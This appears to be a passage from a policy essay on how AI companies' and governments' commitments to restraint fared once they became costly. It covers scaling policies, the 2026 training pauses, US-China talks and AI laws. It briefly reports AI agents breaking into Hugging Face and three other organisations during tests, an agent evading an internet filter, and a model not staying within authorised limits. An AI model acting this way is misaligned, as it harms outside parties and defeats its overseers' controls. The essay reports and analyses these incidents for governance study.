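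Trust earned by giving up worthless weapons probably would not carry over to advanced AI. Existing taboos are also unlikely to help much, although a new one could form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Campaigners would still have to maintain that opposition among people who find today's AI useful, and they would need it in China as well as the United States.

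## What early AI commitments did once they became costly

AI companies and governments began promising restraint in 2023, when few people expected the promises to interfere with anyone's plans for several years. By the summer of 2026, some of them were interfering. The record is short and much of it comes from the companies, but it includes several easily made promises that later became hard to keep.

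### The promise to stop later

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), ARC Evals, a research group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, proposed an easier commitment. Each company would say in advance which abilities its existing safeguards could not handle, and promise to stop if a model reached them before better safeguards were ready. People who feared AI could support this because it might lead to a pause, and those who thought the danger was remote could support it because they did not expect a pause soon.

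A promise to pause if a model reaches a danger level is cheap at first. As a hypothetical example, suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion and its managers see a 5 per cent chance of ever having to pause. The promise then has an expected cost of $250 million, and a reputation for responsibility may be worth more than that. If a model does reach the danger level, the cost rises to $5 billion, and the company has already had most of the benefit to its reputation.

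Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (2023) that companies could agree to a pause with clear conditions and that governments could later enforce it. Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the first such policies did not specify how much risk was acceptable. Other critics feared that the policies would reduce pressure for regulation while leaving each company free to rewrite its own policy.

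The idea spread anyway. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In it, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities.

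The policy had some effect in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with ordinary scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, so it added filters to block such help and tightened security around the model's weights. But it released the model the same day, and about a week earlier it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders. Carrying out the policy took some money and effort but caused no delay that outsiders could see.

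In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, it committed to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The new condition is easy to defend, but the reason for it already held in 2023, when Anthropic made its pledge. If one company stops while equally capable rivals continue, the danger remains and the least cautious companies take the lead, much as in the earlier example of two states racing for a prize. By the time Anthropic added the condition, the danger levels were closer and competition was more intense, so it would have given up more by pausing. The selection objection predicts this outcome. Watson's point about renegotiation also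 applies, because Anthropic only had to renegotiate with itself.

In the rewrite, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop, which was the part that required a real sacrifice. It still tests its models for dangerous abilities and has to explain the results in public. Supporters of the stepping-stone claim can point to these two practices, which a later rule could use.

### OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases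 a dangerous system without comparable protection.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as High in cybersecurity under the framework. It described this as a precaution in the model's system card, and no public disaster had forced it to act. The framework therefore probably influenced how OpenAI released the model, although it did not stop the release.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test because it reached Critical, the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later, after about four weeks of restricted work. Because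 of the rating, the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

OpenAI had another reason for caution besides the threshold. In July, a group of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. When OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra, it had known for 18 days that its agents were probably responsible. The framework gave OpenAI a category for the model and a reason to treat it differently, but the attack had made the danger obvious. We can't tell how strictly OpenAI would have applied the rule if the attack hadn't happened.

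### What led to the pauses of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

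OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The company stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could operate tools. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The table compares these decisions with earlier ones that no public incident had prompted.

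| Decision | Relevant promise | Recent incident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Safety levels in its policy | None known |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, February 2026 | High threshold | None known |
| OpenAI restricts Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical threshold | Attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Critical threshold, in part | Attack on Hugging Face |
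| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer 2026 | Pledge to pause, dropped in February | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI pauses work with tools, September 2026 | None specific to this problem | Agent evades internet filter |

Anthropic's pause is the most informative case. It came about six months after the company had dropped its pledge to pause, so the pledge was not necessary for the pause. OpenAI's September pause also went beyond what its framework required, at least in the 2025 version, whose formal thresholds were based on what a model could do, not on whether it obeyed instructions. In the two cases without a known incident, the promises led to safeguards but not to a pause.

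Both companies also had selfish reasons to pause. An AI company whose agents attack outsiders may lose customers and face lawsuits, so some of this restraint was probably a smaller sacrifice than it looked. Public pressure was another reason, especially after the US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating. The earlier policies may still have helped indirectly. They had given both companies staff and procedures for testing dangerous models, which probably made it easier to decide what to stop.

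### Human control of weapons

Governments have mostly promised less than the companies. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this rule in its 2022 nuclear policy, and China had shown no public sign of wanting machines to launch its missiles. The statement did not restrict AI in early warning or military planning, where armed forces are more likely to want it.

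Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which they had earlier banned blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. No government had claimed otherwise, so the principles required no country to change its plans. In 2021 they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

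Some proposals would ban only weapons that armies have little use for. For example, in a 2018 paper, China limited the category of lethal autonomous weapons to those with several extreme features, one of which was that nobody could switch them off once they had started.

At the convention's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries made a more demanding proposal, to start formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, but Russia, Israel and the United States opposed the approach, and the convention works by consensus. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that, as a compromise, a group of experts will have two years to develop an agreement and recommend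 whether it should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and urged states to find a way to act on an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. For now, the compromise requires governments to commit only their officials' time.

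The opponents include countries with a strong interest in the weapons. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that seven weeks before the conference ended, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. But military need does not explain every position. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, although its army relies heavily on drones. Ukraine may hope that rules would constrain Russia more, or it may have expected Russia to block them, in which case it gave up nothing by supporting them.

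### What China and the United States have agreed

The United States and China held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold talks on it again until 2026, under President Trump. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called them, in advance, the first of his administration. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

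Trump said before that visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House then announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

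Setting up a channel requires almost no sacrifice, but using it could. A government that reports an accident in one of its own laboratories reveals a weakness and accepts some blame. Suppose 80 per cent of trustworthy governments would report such an accident, but only 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones. By Kydd's reasoning, a rival that had thought the government 50 per cent likely to be trustworthy would raise that estimate to 80 per cent after an honest report. The channel could therefore give each side a way to earn trust later, even if creating it earned none. Much depends on whether the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

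The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l* (2026) interpreted this as the next meeting between the two presidents, which took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Press reports up to early December mention no separate session of the dialogue.

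AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying after the summit that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If both governments accepted this, they would have extended the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to all major military operations, as the stepping-stone claim predicts.

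The evidence that US and Chinese leaders agreed on human control of military AI is weak. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts*, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent's wording is also ambiguous, because an army might consider each drone strike too small to count as a major action, even if it carries out thousands of them. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva opposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons.

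| Commitment | What a party would have to give up |
|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Automated decisions to use nuclear weapons, which neither country was known to want |
| Dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Officials' time |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Some secrecy after an accident, if the country chooses to report it |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Major operations without human involvement, on Bessent's account |
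| Talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Nothing until states agree on rules |

George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expects the US and Chinese governments to begin with easier subjects than AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes him as saying that progress on farm trade could "build more mutual trust". But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that the new trade board deals only with non-sensitive goods and leaves out chips and AI. Buying soybeans shows that a government wants soybeans and calmer relations, but not how it would respond to a limit on its best technology.

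The two governments also kept competing over that technology. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. After the trip, Trump said he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a deliberate path from easier to harder commitments. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons, which The Indian Express summarises in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a more capable system might cause far greater damage.

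In the first step, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination could be difficult under competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

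Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, much as Osgood had recommended for governments. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match it. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new abilities. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

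The first step, placing permanent outside evaluators in companies' offices, fits the evidence on verification better than most early agreements do. Amodei expected voluntary standards to work better once such evaluators could verify them, and the same evaluators could later check a limit on training. This step also requires a real concession from companies. A company with problems to hide has more to fear from an outsider in its offices than a careful company does, so accepting one could be evidence that a company is careful. But it would show little if the company could choose friendly evaluators or prevent them from publishing their findings.

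The jump to the second step is large, because a company gives up some secrecy to evaluators but could lose its market position under a limit on progress. Press accounts of the plan give no dates for moving from one step to the next, and the path that Scher and colleagues described has the same weakness.

Some critics questioned Amodei's motives because Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork to go public, and a reputation for care might attract investors. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto lists this reading among several but prefers to take Amodei at his word. Alberto still doubts the plan because neither government wants it. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

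Chinese critics saw the plan as an attempt to hold their country back, and Alberto quotes a Chinese description of it as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to slow down only if China does not overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on chips and chip-making equipment to stop it from doing so. These limits might make American companies more willing to accept the second step, because they would worry less about losing their lead. But the limits could also make China less willing to accept the third step, because it would be agreeing to a pace set by rivals who were already ahead.

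Others thought the plan asked for too little. US Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Mowshowitz was discussing a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Amodei turned his ideas into principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's summary lists five. The first three concern risk assessment, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the fifth is a slower pace for the whole industry. The list again moves from measures that reveal information to measures that restrict what companies can build.

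### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's September essay, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee safety (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

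Most of this requires little of large companies, which already have auditors and board committees for their accounts. An AI auditor could become a burden if it had wide access and published unwelcome findings. Even then, a company could leave the accord without a legal penalty, and the accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI.

The accord could be a first step of the kind Amodei wanted, since both rely on outside checks, but it could also replace his later steps. The conditions for substitution were present, because the heads of several leading companies already supported a demanding proposal when a president who opposed slowing down backed a weaker one on the same subject. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, the nudge displaced the carbon tax in much the same situation. No public document shows that anyone intended the accord to deflect something stronger, whereas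 Mantilla's archives do show such an intent in the 1970s.

### When promises became law

In July 2023 seven AI companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. Three months later Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order turned part of the promise into a legal duty, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

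State laws have lasted longer. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law is good evidence of carry-over, because legislators took a document that companies had invented and made it compulsory. The companies' policies had shown that such a document was practical, and several companies could comply without much new work.

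California's law lets companies choose what to promise. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its pledge to pause. The law may even encourage weaker promises, because a company now risks a fine if it breaks a strict one. This follows from Downs and colleagues' argument that parties facing penalties will prefer rules they can easily keep, but there is no evidence that the risk of a fine influenced Anthropic.

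California had considered a more demanding bill in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic gave cautious support after amendments, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York legislators passed a similar ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk in the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's transparency law. The negotiated version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

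In both states the easier law came after the harder one had met resistance, so it probably displaced little at the time. It is still uncertain whether the easier law will lead back to the harder one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic backed both acts and a similar bill in Illinois, but Amodei no longer considers transparency enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. As evidence for going further, he cites the effect of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on cybersecurity, rather than anything learned from operating the state laws.

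The European Union has gone furthest towards making the original pledge binding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply, and companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. So when Anthropic removed the promise to stop from its own policy, a form of it still applied to the company in Europe. Anthropic still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but EU officials can question them and, under the act's timetable, have been able to impose fines since August 2026.

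The EU has already postponed other duties. Governments accepted the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and policing, years before companies were due to start complying on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that delayed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
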